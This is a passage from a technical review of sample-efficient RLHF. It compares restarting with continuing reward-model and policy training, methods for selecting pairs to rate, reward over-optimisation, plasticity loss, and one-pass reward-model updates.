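They call this constant an affirmative nudge. The paper doesn't give its size, but if it were 0.05, the two responses in the example above would get signals of +0.28 and −0.18 instead of +0.23 and −0.23.

The paper shows that the nudge works but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a negative signal takes probability away from a response, and Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this probability can move to responses nobody has judged. The nudge makes pushes towards the policy's own responses slightly stronger than pushes away from them.

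How the policy picked its tokens may also matter. If a policy draws responses exactly according to its own probabilities, adding a constant to every signal has no average effect, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and the upward pushes cancel out. But here the policy drew only from its five most likely tokens. If those five have a combined probability of 90%, the nudge steadily moves the other 10% towards them, which should make the policy less likely to drift into odd wording.

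Researchers who train models on old responses use a similar adjustment. Asghari and colleagues' policy update is a variant of REINFORCE, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from each reward. Their baseline is ½, and adding ε is the same as lowering it to ½ − ε. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that, when responses come from a model unlike the current policy, the baseline controls the balance of positive and negative examples and is essential to good performance. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes another method, AsymRE, that lowers the baseline so that good responses count for more.

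The reward model could also have caused the collapse. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) studied a loop in which the policy's responses become the data for the next reward model. They proved that ordinary training ignores part of the policy's true objective, which is the effect of its responses on later scores. A policy trained to account for this effect would avoid overrated responses, because raters would soon correct their scores. They also found that when an ordinary policy exploits overrated responses, retraining the reward model on the results can reinforce its errors.

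In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what the rater wanted. Asghari and colleagues' reward model may also have been too simple, since it had to imitate a much larger one. But the theory assumes that the reward model trains almost to completion between policy updates, whereas incremental training adjusts it only slightly. Gauthier and colleagues' remedy is also quite different from the nudge. They penalise the policy for responses that would shift the reward model in the policy's favour.

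Asghari and colleagues report only the win rate, but the reward model's scores during the collapse would help identify the cause. If the scores kept rising while the win rate fell, the policy was exploiting the reward model. If both fell, the problem was probably in the policy update.

### Choosing the pair that divides the reward model

The fourth method adds 100 heads to the reward model to estimate how uncertain it is. Each head is the sum of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from every choice. At first, the fixed networks give each response 100 different arbitrary scores. The trainable networks learn to cancel these differences for the kinds of responses the rater has judged. The heads' scores should therefore be similar for those kinds of responses and vary more for unfamiliar ones.

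All the heads use the same large network to read the text, so they add less than 5% to the number of parameters. They only help choose pairs for rating, and the reward model's main head still provides the scores that train the policy.

For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and every head predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs. The rater gets the pair on which the predictions have the greatest variance. A constructed example with four heads shows how this differs from choosing a close contest:

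| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear winner | 0.90, 0.88, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.0002 |
| Agreed toss-up | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Disputed | 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average prediction is close to 50% for both the toss-up and the disputed pair, so a reward model with one head could not distinguish them. Another rating of the toss-up would improve a model with several heads very little, because all its heads already predict that raters are split. A rating of the disputed pair is more useful because it shows which heads are wrong.

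In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the model has to say whether a comment about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer in different words. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral", which requires the rater to choose between two different answers.

However, the team produced this example before training the heads on any ratings. At that stage the heads disagree because their weights are random, and they disagree most about responses that the underlying network represents very differently. Choosing two dissimilar responses might work nearly as well early in training, but the team didn't test this.

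### The results and the thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues plot the four win rates as curves against the number of choices, without a table of values. Restarting and plain incremental training both did much better than fixed data, and the fourth method, incremental training with pair selection, did best. The paper's tenfold reduction in ratings applies only to the complete fourth method, and it gives no figure for restarting or plain incremental training.

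The paper also projects that the fourth method would match a billion fixed-data choices with only a million, a thousandfold saving. To get this figure, the team fitted a curve to the win rates of each of the two methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of choices, a is the number at which the curve passes 50%, and b controls how fast losses shrink as n grows. If a policy loses 30% of comparisons, ten times as many choices would reduce this to 24% with b at 0.1, or to 19% with b at 0.2.

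The paper doesn't give the fitted values, but for the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the fourth method as for fixed data. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the saving at 20,000 choices is still tenfold, a ratio of 2 gives a 500-fold saving at a million choices, and a ratio of 1.5 gives only about 70-fold.

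The projection also goes far beyond the data. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so a million choices is five times as many and a billion is 5,000 times as many. The thousandfold figure therefore depends mainly on how fixed-data training would perform with a billion choices, which nobody is likely to collect. At Skywork's lowest price of $0.10 per comparison, a billion would cost $100 million.

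The formula assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. Fixed-data training might level off, because the starting model rarely writes the best responses, so raters never see them. If fixed-data training levelled off below the fourth method's win rate, no number of fixed-data choices would be enough to match it, and the saving would have no finite value. If the fourth method levelled off first, the saving would stop growing.

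### A tenfold saving without training the policy

Some of the same researchers had already found a tenfold saving in a simpler experiment. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues kept the weights of Gemini Nano, a small Google model, fixed and updated only a reward model, after every 32 choices. To measure progress, they had the reward model pick the best of 100 Nano responses, and a simulated rater compared it with a single ordinary response. This avoided reinforcement learning, whose results depend heavily on poorly understood tuning.

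For each training prompt, Nano wrote 100 candidate responses. The team compared four ways of choosing two of them for rating:

- Passive exploration takes two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with high scores from a single reward model.
- Infomax takes the pair on which several heads' predictions vary most, which is the rule that Asghari and colleagues later used.
- Double Thompson sampling picks a head at random and takes its favourite response, then draws other heads until it finds one with a different favourite.

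Double Thompson sampling did best on average over five runs. It needed about a tenth as many choices to reach the level that passive exploration reached after 30,000. Both methods updated the reward model equally often and used the same fixed policy, so this reduction came entirely from better pairs.

Infomax did very well at first but finished far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it wastes ratings on poor responses whenever their exact scores are uncertain. Suppose every head scores A highest, but the heads differ on whether C or D is worst. Infomax will compare C with D, which doesn't help find a better response than A. Double Thompson sampling always includes A, because every head scores it highest.

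Two years later the team used infomax anyway, and the 2026 paper doesn't compare it with double Thompson sampling. Infomax may suit a policy that keeps learning, because the policy gradually stops producing poor responses that would waste ratings. Infomax also chose from only 16 candidates in the later experiment, instead of 100.

The 2024 paper includes a case of a wrong prediction that frequent updates did not correct. The simulated rater preferred one of two responses 57.5% of the time. At some points, double Thompson sampling's reward model predicted that the other would win, but its heads still gave different predictions, and by 40,000 choices it ranked the two correctly. The reward model trained with Boltzmann exploration still ranked them incorrectly, although it too was updated on new ratings after every 32 choices. Boltzmann exploration has only one prediction for each response,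 so it had no measure of how uncertain that prediction was.

All the curves in this experiment appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of their reward model, whose trainable part was very small. The 2026 models had far more trainable weights, so they may continue improving for longer. Even so, the earlier result is a reason to doubt a formula in which the win rate always rises towards 100%.

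### Pair selection in other teams' experiments

Other researchers have combined pair selection with a policy that learns continuously. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes SEA, which outperformed earlier selection methods with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In November 2026, Singhal, Huang and Fayek extended this idea in *AERO* by also choosing which prompts need a rating, a next step that Asghari and colleagues had suggested.

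In AERO, the policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each head of the reward model picks the one it scores highest. If the picks are divided, the prompt goes to a simulated rater. If the heads mostly agree, the reward model itself labels a pair of responses it is confident about, and the policy learns from that label. The reward model never trains on its own labels, because this could reinforce its mistakes.

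Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with SEA and with online DPO, which sends random pairs to the rater. They tested the final policies on AlpacaEval, using scores that correct for the length of the answers. The number of ratings is in brackets:

| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 10.1% | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
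| Llama, 8 billion | 29.7% | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |
| Llama, 1 billion | 8.1% | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |

With the largest model, AERO reached 40.6% after 6,600 ratings, which matches online DPO's result with about a sixth of the ratings, though in a single run. All three methods updated the policy after every batch of 128 prompts, so more frequent updates don't explain why AERO needed fewer ratings. The smaller Llama model did worse in all three runs when the team sent the same share of prompts to the rater but picked them at random.

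These results suggest that pair and prompt selection could account for much of the tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold. If selection saved that much in their own experiment, and the savings multiply, the rest of the incremental method would account for another two- to fivefold.

The team's own evidence for pair selection is the gap between the third and fourth curves. Both methods used the same nudge, schedule and policy updates. The fourth also had a more complex main head, but the team found that this did not help the other methods, so the gap should be almost entirely due to the choice of pairs.

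### Shorter rounds and more policy training

The comparison between restarting and incremental training is much harder to interpret. The restarting method used rounds of 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 choices it had not finished its first round and could not have matched the result. That first round used the starting model's responses, which made it the same as fixed-data training. Only after 51,200 choices did the method produce a policy trained on ratings of an improved policy's responses.

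Shorter rounds work better, as Asghari and colleagues acknowledge. Restarting after every batch would take too much computing, but moderately short rounds would not. Restarting every 2,560 choices would give eight rounds by 20,480. The eight reward models would process about 92,000 comparisons in total, less than half the 200,000 used to train one fixed-data model, and the eight policies together would take fewer steps than that model's policy. Restarting at this interval might come much closer to matching incremental training, and it could use the same rule for choosing pairs.

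The nudge and the extra policy training give incremental training a further advantage. In the paper's description of fixed-data training, the policy takes one step per batch of ratings, so 20,000 ratings give it about 312 steps. An incremental policy gets about 625 steps and learns from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest. Policy training takes computing power but no human effort, so a developer with only 20,000 ratings could train the policy for longer, which might help or might just lead to over-optimisation.

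A fairer test would give every method the same nudge, the same number of policy steps and the same way of choosing responses for those steps. Without those controls, the experiment can't show how much of the reduction in ratings comes from keeping the weights.

### From a simulated rater to people

The same simulated rater provided the training choices and judged the finished policies. A policy that learned the simulator's quirks could therefore win more often without necessarily pleasing people more, and a method that learns faster might pick up those quirks faster. In the 2024 experiment, the simulated rater matched about 75% of people's choices between responses in Anthropic's datasets. Asghari and colleagues don't report the agreement rate for the newer experiment.

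The simulator also made it possible to try different settings without collecting human ratings. With real people, a developer can reuse ratings of the starting model's responses for any number of fixed-data training runs. An incremental method needs new ratings every time the developer changes a setting, because the policy then writes different responses. Ten trial runs of 20,000 ratings each would use 200,000 ratings, which cancels the saving. A developer could avoid this by tuning with a simulated rater and using people only for the final run, if the same settings work for both.

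Fixed-data training also used judgements that aren't included in the count of choices. With 200,000 choices, the team had about 20 saved policies to select from, and testing each on 1,000 prompts took about 20,000 more judgements.

People would also be slower, and incremental training must wait for the last choice in each batch. If each batch of 64 took five minutes, as the slowest Skywork comparisons did, 20,000 choices would take 26 hours, and 64 people would have to be available the whole time.

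Asghari and colleagues say they did not intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce the results. The prompts and the simulated rater are internal to Google, and the paper omits the size of the nudge, the strength of the penalty and the learning rates. Singhal and colleagues cite the paper but do not include its method in their comparison. But the nudge and the variance rule are simple enough that an outside team could add them one at a time to the code released with SEA.

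## An experiment in which restarting beat continuing

The comparison by Asghari and colleagues left open how much keeping the weights helps. A smaller 2025 experiment by Wolf and colleagues comes closer to an answer. They had a simulated rater judge the latest policy's responses in every round, and they varied what each round kept from earlier ones. Policies did best when they restarted from the starting model and worst when they continued from their latest weights.

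### Four rounds of 1,000 ratings

The team made their starting model by fine-tuning a 410-million-parameter language model on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of 52,000 instructions. Each round then had three steps:

1. The latest policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the simulated rater, a model with 7 billion parameters, picks the better one.
2. A new reward model with 70 million or 160 million parameters trains on the ratings, going through them five times.
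3. The policy trains against this reward model for 6,000 steps.

Every version of the experiment therefore used 4,000 comparisons in four rounds. The team ran nearly all versions with eight random seeds and one with four. To check for over-optimisation, they used both the reward model and the simulated rater to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unused instructions every 300 steps.

The KL penalty was very weak. With β at 0.0001, a divergence of 200 from the reference model lowers a policy's reward by 0.02 points, the difference between a 50% and a 50.5% chance of winning a comparison. First-round policies diverged by more than 200. Over a response of 256 tokens, the longest the team allowed, a divergence of 200 means each token was typically about 2.2 times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. The number of training steps limited how far the policies diverged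 much more than the penalty did.

The restarted and continued policies had different reference models, but the KL penalty was too small for this to explain much of the difference between the policies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also reports that a KL penalty did not change how much true reward a policy had at a given divergence.

### What each round can keep

| What carries over | Options |
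|---|---|
| Ratings | Only the latest 1,000; a sample of 1,000 with equal shares from every round; all ratings so far |
| Reward models | Only the latest; all so far, using their average or lowest score; one model with the average of their weights |
| Policy | Restart from the starting model; continue from the latest policy; begin from a blend |

The blend is a weighted average of two sets of weights:

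new start = (1 − η) × start of the previous round + η × end of the previous round

The policy restarts when η is 0 and continues when η is 1. When η is 0.5, the second round begins halfway between the starting model and the first trained policy. The policy can still move further from the starting model over several rounds, but each round first undoes half of the previous round's change.

Since every version reset the reward model, the experiment tests only whether to reset the policy.

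The team compared the three rules for ratings only on restarted policies, and the continued policies all used sampled ratings. So the fair comparison for a continued policy is a restarted policy that also used sampled ratings. That policy did less well than the overall winner, a restarted policy that used all the ratings.

### Old ratings were still useful

Restarting the policy and pooling all the ratings, as Anthropic did in its weekly retraining, gave the best results. With each round, the reward model's scores came closer to the rater's and the policies improved. In the first round, policies that moved more than about 200 from the starting model got negative average scores from the rater. By the fourth round, restarted policies still got positive average scores at that distance under all three rules for ratings.

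The gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* predicts that repeated rounds will reduce extremal over-optimisation but not regressional over-optimisation. The extremal kind occurs when a policy produces responses unlike any that people have rated, and new ratings can cover those responses. The regressional kind can occur whenever the reward model makes random errors, even on familiar kinds of responses, because the highest-scoring response is often one whose score happens to be too high.

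Average scores can hide mistakes about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the reward model's and the rater's scores. As a policy trained, the two distributions became more alike until its responses resembled the ones the rater had judged for that round, and then they moved apart again. This happened in all four rounds, and fastest in the first. A reward model was most reliable on responses similar to the rated ones, which is a premise of the argument for fresh ratings.

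Older ratings were useful too. A policy did slightly better when its reward model was trained on a sample from all four rounds, with only 250 new ratings, than when its reward model had 1,000 new ratings. One possible reason is that a restarted policy begins each round by writing the same kinds of responses as the starting model, so its reward model has to score those correctly as well as the responses that later policies write. A continued policy no longer writes those early responses, so it might benefit less from old ratings.

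Pooling did better than either alternative, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. By the fourth round it gave the reward model four times as many ratings as the others did, so its advantage may come mostly from quantity. This hardly matters to a developer trying to save human effort, because all three rules need 4,000 comparisons from raters, and the other two leave most of them out of the final reward model. Pooling adds only computing. Its reward models processed 50,000 comparisons over the four rounds, counting repeats, instead of 20,000.

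When the models had 70 million parameters, keeping old reward models was a poor substitute for keeping old ratings, because averaging the reward models' scores or weights did about as well as using the latest one alone. With 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score from all the reward models came close to pooling the ratings by the fourth round, but it required scoring every response with up to four models.

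Restarting with pooled ratings does not always work. Branwen's folk-tune policies kept collapsing with this method, though each round added only about a third as many hand ratings.

### Why the continued policies did not recover

The continued policies over-optimised in the first and second rounds. In the third and fourth rounds, their average score from the rater never rose above zero. Restarted policies that used the same rule for ratings improved in every round.

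The second round gives the clearest evidence about resetting the policy. Until then, the rated responses in both versions come from the starting model and from a first-round policy trained in the same way, so the reward models differ only by chance, and the main difference is where the policy starts its second round of training. From the third round on, the rater sees responses from different policies, and a policy stuck on poor responses also produces poor training data for the next reward model.

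However, the continued policies were also trained for longer. They had taken 12,000 steps from the starting model by the end of the second round and 24,000 by the end of the fourth. A restarted policy never took more than 6,000, so it had less opportunity to over-optimise. A developer who planned to continue would probably take fewer steps in each round, perhaps 1,500, or stop when the policy began to get worse. Wolf and colleagues recommend early stopping for policies that don't restart. Their result is strong evidence against continuing from a policy that has already got worse, but weaker evidence against continuing from a good one.

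They blame the failure to recover on falling entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over different tokens. In the worked example with four styles, suppose that over-optimisation continues until the policy writes the overrated style C 99.9% of the time, and new ratings then correct C's score. Reinforcement learning can only make a better style more likely after the policy has written it, and in a batch of 32 responses there is a 97% chance that every one is a C. They would then all get the same low score, so the policy couldn't learn which style is better. A restarted policy writes A or B 96% of the time, so the corrected reward model can steer it from the first batch.

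Divergence also built up from round to round, so the continued and blended policies both began the fourth round far from the starting model.

Blended policies improved steadily on average, but seeds that had badly over-optimised early did not recover either. Blending worked much better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger model guides recovery better and policies over-optimise less against it, so less damage carries into the blend. This fits the link that Gauthier and colleagues found between collapse and overly simple reward models. Wolf and colleagues think blending could eventually match or beat restarting, which has to relearn everything in each round.

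### The penalty for starting from old weights

Keeping old weights can be harmful even when nothing has gone wrong. In the best-known demonstration, *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image-recognition networks on a random half of a set of labelled images, then continued training them on the whole set. They compared these with networks trained on the whole set from new random weights. Both groups finished with the same data, so only the starting weights differed.

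| Images and model | Accuracy after restarting | Accuracy after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep network, basic training algorithm | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, deep network, Adam algorithm | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, deep network, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, deep network, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression, basic algorithm | 40.5% | 39.6% |

These figures are for images not used to train the networks. The continued network fit its training images as well as the restarted one, so a developer who watched only the training error would miss the problem. Logistic regression, a simple model whose training problem has a single best solution, lost very little from continuing. A few passes through the first half of the data were enough to harm the continued network.

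Ash and Adams also added images 1,000 at a time and retrained after each addition, which is much like refitting a reward model after each batch of ratings. Restarting's lead in accuracy over continuing grew as more images arrived. Some training settings closed the gap, but only by making the network lose most of what it had learned in earlier rounds, and training then took as long as a restart.

Their remedy, called shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each round. With λ at 0.6, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.30 plus noise. Networks that began each round this way were as accurate as restarted ones and trained faster. The researchers found that new images normally change a continued network's weights much more than familiar images do. Shrinking the weights makes the network's predictions about familiar images less confident,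 so the two groups influence the weights more equally. Wolf and colleagues' blend is a similar compromise, but it moves the weights towards the starting model instead of towards zero.

The finding applies more directly to reward models than to policies, because a reward model learns to predict labels from a growing dataset, as these networks did, while a policy learns from rewards for its own responses. It is also a reason for caution about keeping a reward model's weights, something Wolf and colleagues never tried.

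In RLHF, however, a restart goes back to a pretrained language model rather than to random weights. Ash and Adams found that starting from a network trained on a different dataset often helped when the new dataset was small and hurt when it was large, and sets of ratings are small compared with pretraining data. They also trained their networks on each dataset until the networks fitted it almost perfectly, whereas an incremental reward model that uses each rating once never fits its data that closely.

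### Loss of plasticity in language models

Researchers now treat the problem as part of a wider one, loss of plasticity, in which a network gets worse at learning new things after long training. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens per language, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese to measure how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy.

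At first, larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, but all the models eventually got worse. The decline began immediately after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. A formula fitted to the results gives the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins:

T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

where P is the number of parameters. For 314 million parameters, T is about 138, or 690 billion tokens. By comparison, four rounds of policy training in Wolf and colleagues' experiment come to about 200 million tokens, assuming 32 responses per step, each of the maximum length. If reinforcement learning wears a network out at anything like the same rate, ordinary loss of plasticity cannot be why the continued policies failed. For a model with 9 billion parameters, the size that Asghari and colleagues used, the formula gives about 11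 trillion tokens, though this goes far beyond the sizes tested. Pretraining counts towards the total too, but restarting from a pretrained model doesn't undo it.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found no single cause of the decline. Average weight size, the share of nearly inactive units and unusual attention patterns all changed during training, but none consistently matched it.

A much shorter period of narrow training can also make a language model hard to improve. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of a 4-billion-parameter model on two passes through a set of worked mathematics solutions and another on 32 passes, then trained both with reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the two versions scored almost the same on a mathematics test (15.2% after two passes and 15.8% after 32), but the 32-pass version had an entropy of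 only 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the two-pass version. Reinforcement learning then improved the 32-pass version much less, and changed its weights less even though its training signals were larger.

To repair the over-trained model, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model, typically in equal parts, and reset the neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The model could then improve through reinforcement learning again. This repair is similar to Wolf and colleagues' blend, and it fits their explanation that lost variety was the obstacle. But that model's over-training came from copying examples, and a policy that keeps training through RLHF may lose variety in a different way.

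### Forgetting is a separate problem

A network can remain good at learning and still lose old skills, which researchers call forgetting. The evidence on forgetting is more favourable to continuing, although frequent updates might seem likely to cause it because each one changes the weights to suit the latest ratings.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught language models with 3 billion parameters to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools. They trained some on example answers and others by reinforcement learning on the models' own responses. For the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning harmed the models' results on unrelated tests much less. A 7-billion-parameter robot model showed the same pattern.

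The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that a policy learning from its own responses stays close to the original because it can only reinforce what it already sometimes writes. When they trained a model on only the correct responses from its current version, with no penalty for incorrect ones, it forgot about as little as it did with the penalty. When they used correct and incorrect responses from other sources, the model forgot about as much as one that learned from examples. Training on the model's own responses, rather than penalizing incorrect ones, therefore seems to protect old skills.

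This protection depends on the reward being right. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so their policies could stop changing once they solved the task. A policy that exploits a faulty reward model may have to change a lot to get the highest score, and Wolf and colleagues' continued policies did change a lot. If divergence predicts forgetting in their experiment too, those policies probably lost old skills as well as variety.

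Staying close to the original model doesn't guarantee variety either. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can leave a model able to solve fewer of them. Learning from its own responses improves the model most on problems it already solves, and this interferes with its ability to solve the others.

### From rounds of 1,000 to batches of 64

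A policy in Wolf and colleagues' experiment took 6,000 training steps between one set of ratings and the next, compared with two in Asghari and colleagues' incremental training. Per 1,000 ratings, the policy took 6,000 steps in the first experiment and about 31 in the second. An incremental policy has much less time to collapse onto an overrated style before new ratings lower that style's score, so it may never reach the state from which the continued policies could not recover.

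Only some of the other differences favour incremental training. Its models were far larger than Wolf and colleagues', and a larger reward model should be harder to exploit. But its KL reference moved with every update, while theirs stayed fixed within each round, so slow drift could be a greater risk. Incremental training did collapse until Asghari and colleagues added the affirmative nudge, which Wolf and colleagues' continued policies lacked.

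*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a case in which continuing worked well. After a period of policy training, the method refits the reward model to the original ratings, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. In the worked example, each early comparison of C with B would count about fifteen times as much. The same policy then trains further against the new reward model. Without any new ratings, it reached a higher reward than with standard training, which stopped improving. Continuing can therefore help if the reward model improves before the policy has gone too far. This is close to a test of resetting because the ratings stayed the same, but the experiment compared two reward models and did not include a restarted policy.

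The missing experiment would give every version the same ratings and vary only which models are reset. A developer could train four versions: one that resets both the policy and the reward model, one that resets neither, one that resets only the policy, and one that resets only the reward model. In each round, the rater would judge an equal number of responses from each version, and all four would train on all the ratings. They would also need the same fixed KL reference. Because a restarted policy takes fewer steps in total than a continued one, the developer would have to run the comparison twice, once with equal steps per round and once with equal steps since the starting model. A drawback of sharing ratings is that only a quarter of the responses would come from each version's own policy.

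Small models would make it possible to test even very frequent restarts. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours on one graphics processor. Restarting after every 64 comparisons would split 4,000 comparisons into about 62 rounds, which would take roughly three weeks per seed at the same speed.

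## Updating a reward model once per rating without revisiting old ones

An incremental reward model adjusts its weights for each new comparison and doesn't use that comparison again. A model refitted to the whole history is fitted to all the comparisons together, so it might learn more from the same ratings. But each refit has to go through a longer history than the last, usually several times, because no formula gives the best weights directly.

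Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for a simple reward model that uses each comparison once and keeps only a compact summary of earlier ones. The proof appears in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, which they later published as *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*.

### A score built from fixed features

Their reward model describes each response to a prompt with d numbers, called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight:

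reward = θ₁ × feature 1 + θ₂ × feature 2 + … + θ_d × feature d

Training adjusts only the weights θ and keeps the features fixed. In a language model, the features can be the outputs of the last layer, with the rest of the network frozen. Li and colleagues used 4,096 such features.

People choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference in reward. The model therefore needs only the list of differences z between the features of Y and those of Y'. The predicted chance that Y wins is

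p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·z))

where θ·z multiplies each weight by the matching difference and adds up the results.

### The update, line by line

Besides the weights, the method keeps a running matrix M with one row and one column per feature. It starts with a number λ along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After each rating:

1. Calculate the gradient, g = (p − y) × z, where y is 1 if the rater picked Y and 0 if the rater picked Y'.
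2. Add the new comparison to a temporary copy of the matrix: M' = M + η × p(1 − p) × zzᵀ. Here η is the step size, and zzᵀ is the table of every difference multiplied by every other.
3. Change the weights to θ − η × (inverse of M') × g.
4. If the weights now exceed a preset limit, move them back to the nearest allowed values.
5. Recalculate p with the new weights and add p(1 − p) × zzᵀ to M permanently. Discard the comparison.

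The matrix has large entries for features that past comparisons have measured well, so its inverse makes the steps for those features small. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model gives each option a 50% chance of being chosen, but about 0.01 when it gives one option a 99% chance, because an almost certain choice gives little information about the size of the gap.

Suppose a response has two features, specificity and friendliness, with weights of 1 and 0. M has diagonal entries of 20 for specificity and 1 for friendliness, and zeros elsewhere. With λ at 1, about 76 even contests between responses that differed only in specificity, by one point, would produce this matrix.

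In the next comparison, Y is one point more specific and one point friendlier than Y'. The model gives Y a 73% chance, but the rater picks Y'. The gradient is 0.73 for both features. With η at 1, M' has 20.2 and 1.2 on the diagonal and 0.2 in the other two places. Multiplying its inverse by the gradient gives a change of 0.03 for specificity and 0.61 for friendliness. A plain gradient step, with its size chosen to change this prediction equally, divides the blame evenly:

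| | Specificity weight | Friendliness weight | Chance that Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rating | 1.00 | 0.00 | 73% |
| After the one-pass update | 0.97 | −0.61 | 59% |
| After a plain gradient step | 0.68 | −0.32 | 59% |

The one-pass update attributes almost all of the surprise to friendliness, which no earlier comparison had measured. Finally, it adds 0.24 to all four entries of M. The two off-diagonal entries record that this comparison measured the features together and could not separate them.

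In *Jointly Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2022) developed an earlier version of this approach that solved a small optimisation problem after each result. Li and colleagues replaced that problem with an approximation that can be calculated directly from a formula, so the time per rating stays constant.

### How much one pass loses

The theorem measures performance by regret, the total reward that users miss while the system is learning:

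regret = sum over all comparisons of (best possible reward − average reward of the two responses shown)

If the best response is worth 2 and the user sees responses worth 2 and 1, that comparison adds 0.5 to the regret. A system therefore can't keep regret low if it pairs each good response with a terrible one to learn from the contrast.

Li and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the regret after T comparisons is at most proportional to

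d × √(κT)

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per comparison therefore halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, that the features and weights have limited size, and that every choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same true weights. The system must also show the response with the highest predicted reward, together with a second one chosen for high reward and an exploration bonus.

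κ is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most one-sided comparison possible, where p is one response's chance of being preferred over the other. It is about 5 if no response has more than a 73% chance, and 101 if some have a 99% chance. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) warns that theorists often treat κ as a harmless constant, although it grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Li and colleagues measured a κ of about 172 in their training.

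An earlier guarantee for full refitting was proportional to κ instead of √κ, which makes it about 13 times as large when κ is 172. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the extra factor came from a loose analysis of refitting and that later proofs removed it. The larger guarantee therefore doesn't mean that refitting learns less.

Zhang and colleagues studied a similar problem in which the system shows one option at a time and observes a result, such as yes or no. The main term of their one-pass guarantee depends on T, κ and d in the same way as the best guarantees for refitting. But it also grows with the square of the largest allowed weights, unlike the best refitting guarantee. They attribute this to using each result only once. In simulations with yes-or-no results, a full-refit method had the lowest regret but used the most computation, and the one-pass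 method had modestly higher regret. With counts as results, the one-pass method again had modestly higher regret but needed only a thousandth of the computation. This suggests that one-pass updating performs only slightly worse than refitting when the features are fixed.

| | One-pass update | Full refit after every rating |
|---|---|---|
| Time for rating number t | Constant | Grows as t × log t |
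| Total time for T ratings | Grows as T | Grows as T² × log T |
| Memory as ratings accumulate | Constant | Grows with T |

The matrix stays the same size as ratings accumulate, but it grows with the square of the number of features. With 4,096 features, it has 16.8 million entries, so it takes less memory than storing the feature differences only when there are more than 4,096 comparisons. For a network with 8 billion trainable weights, the matrix would need 64 billion billion entries.

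Refitting less often is another way to save computation. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method that refits only occasionally, so its average time per result grows as (log t)². Its guarantee has the same leading term as that of their one-pass method, and in their simulations it performed about as well or slightly worse, but it has to store all the data. In this setting, at least, a developer can leave long gaps between full refits with little loss in performance.

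### Tests with language models

The settings in Li and colleagues' proof restrict the weights too much to use with a language model. Even if the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, λ is about 1.1 million with 4,096 features. The weights could then move by no more than about 0.12 over 30,000 comparisons, however consistently people chose.

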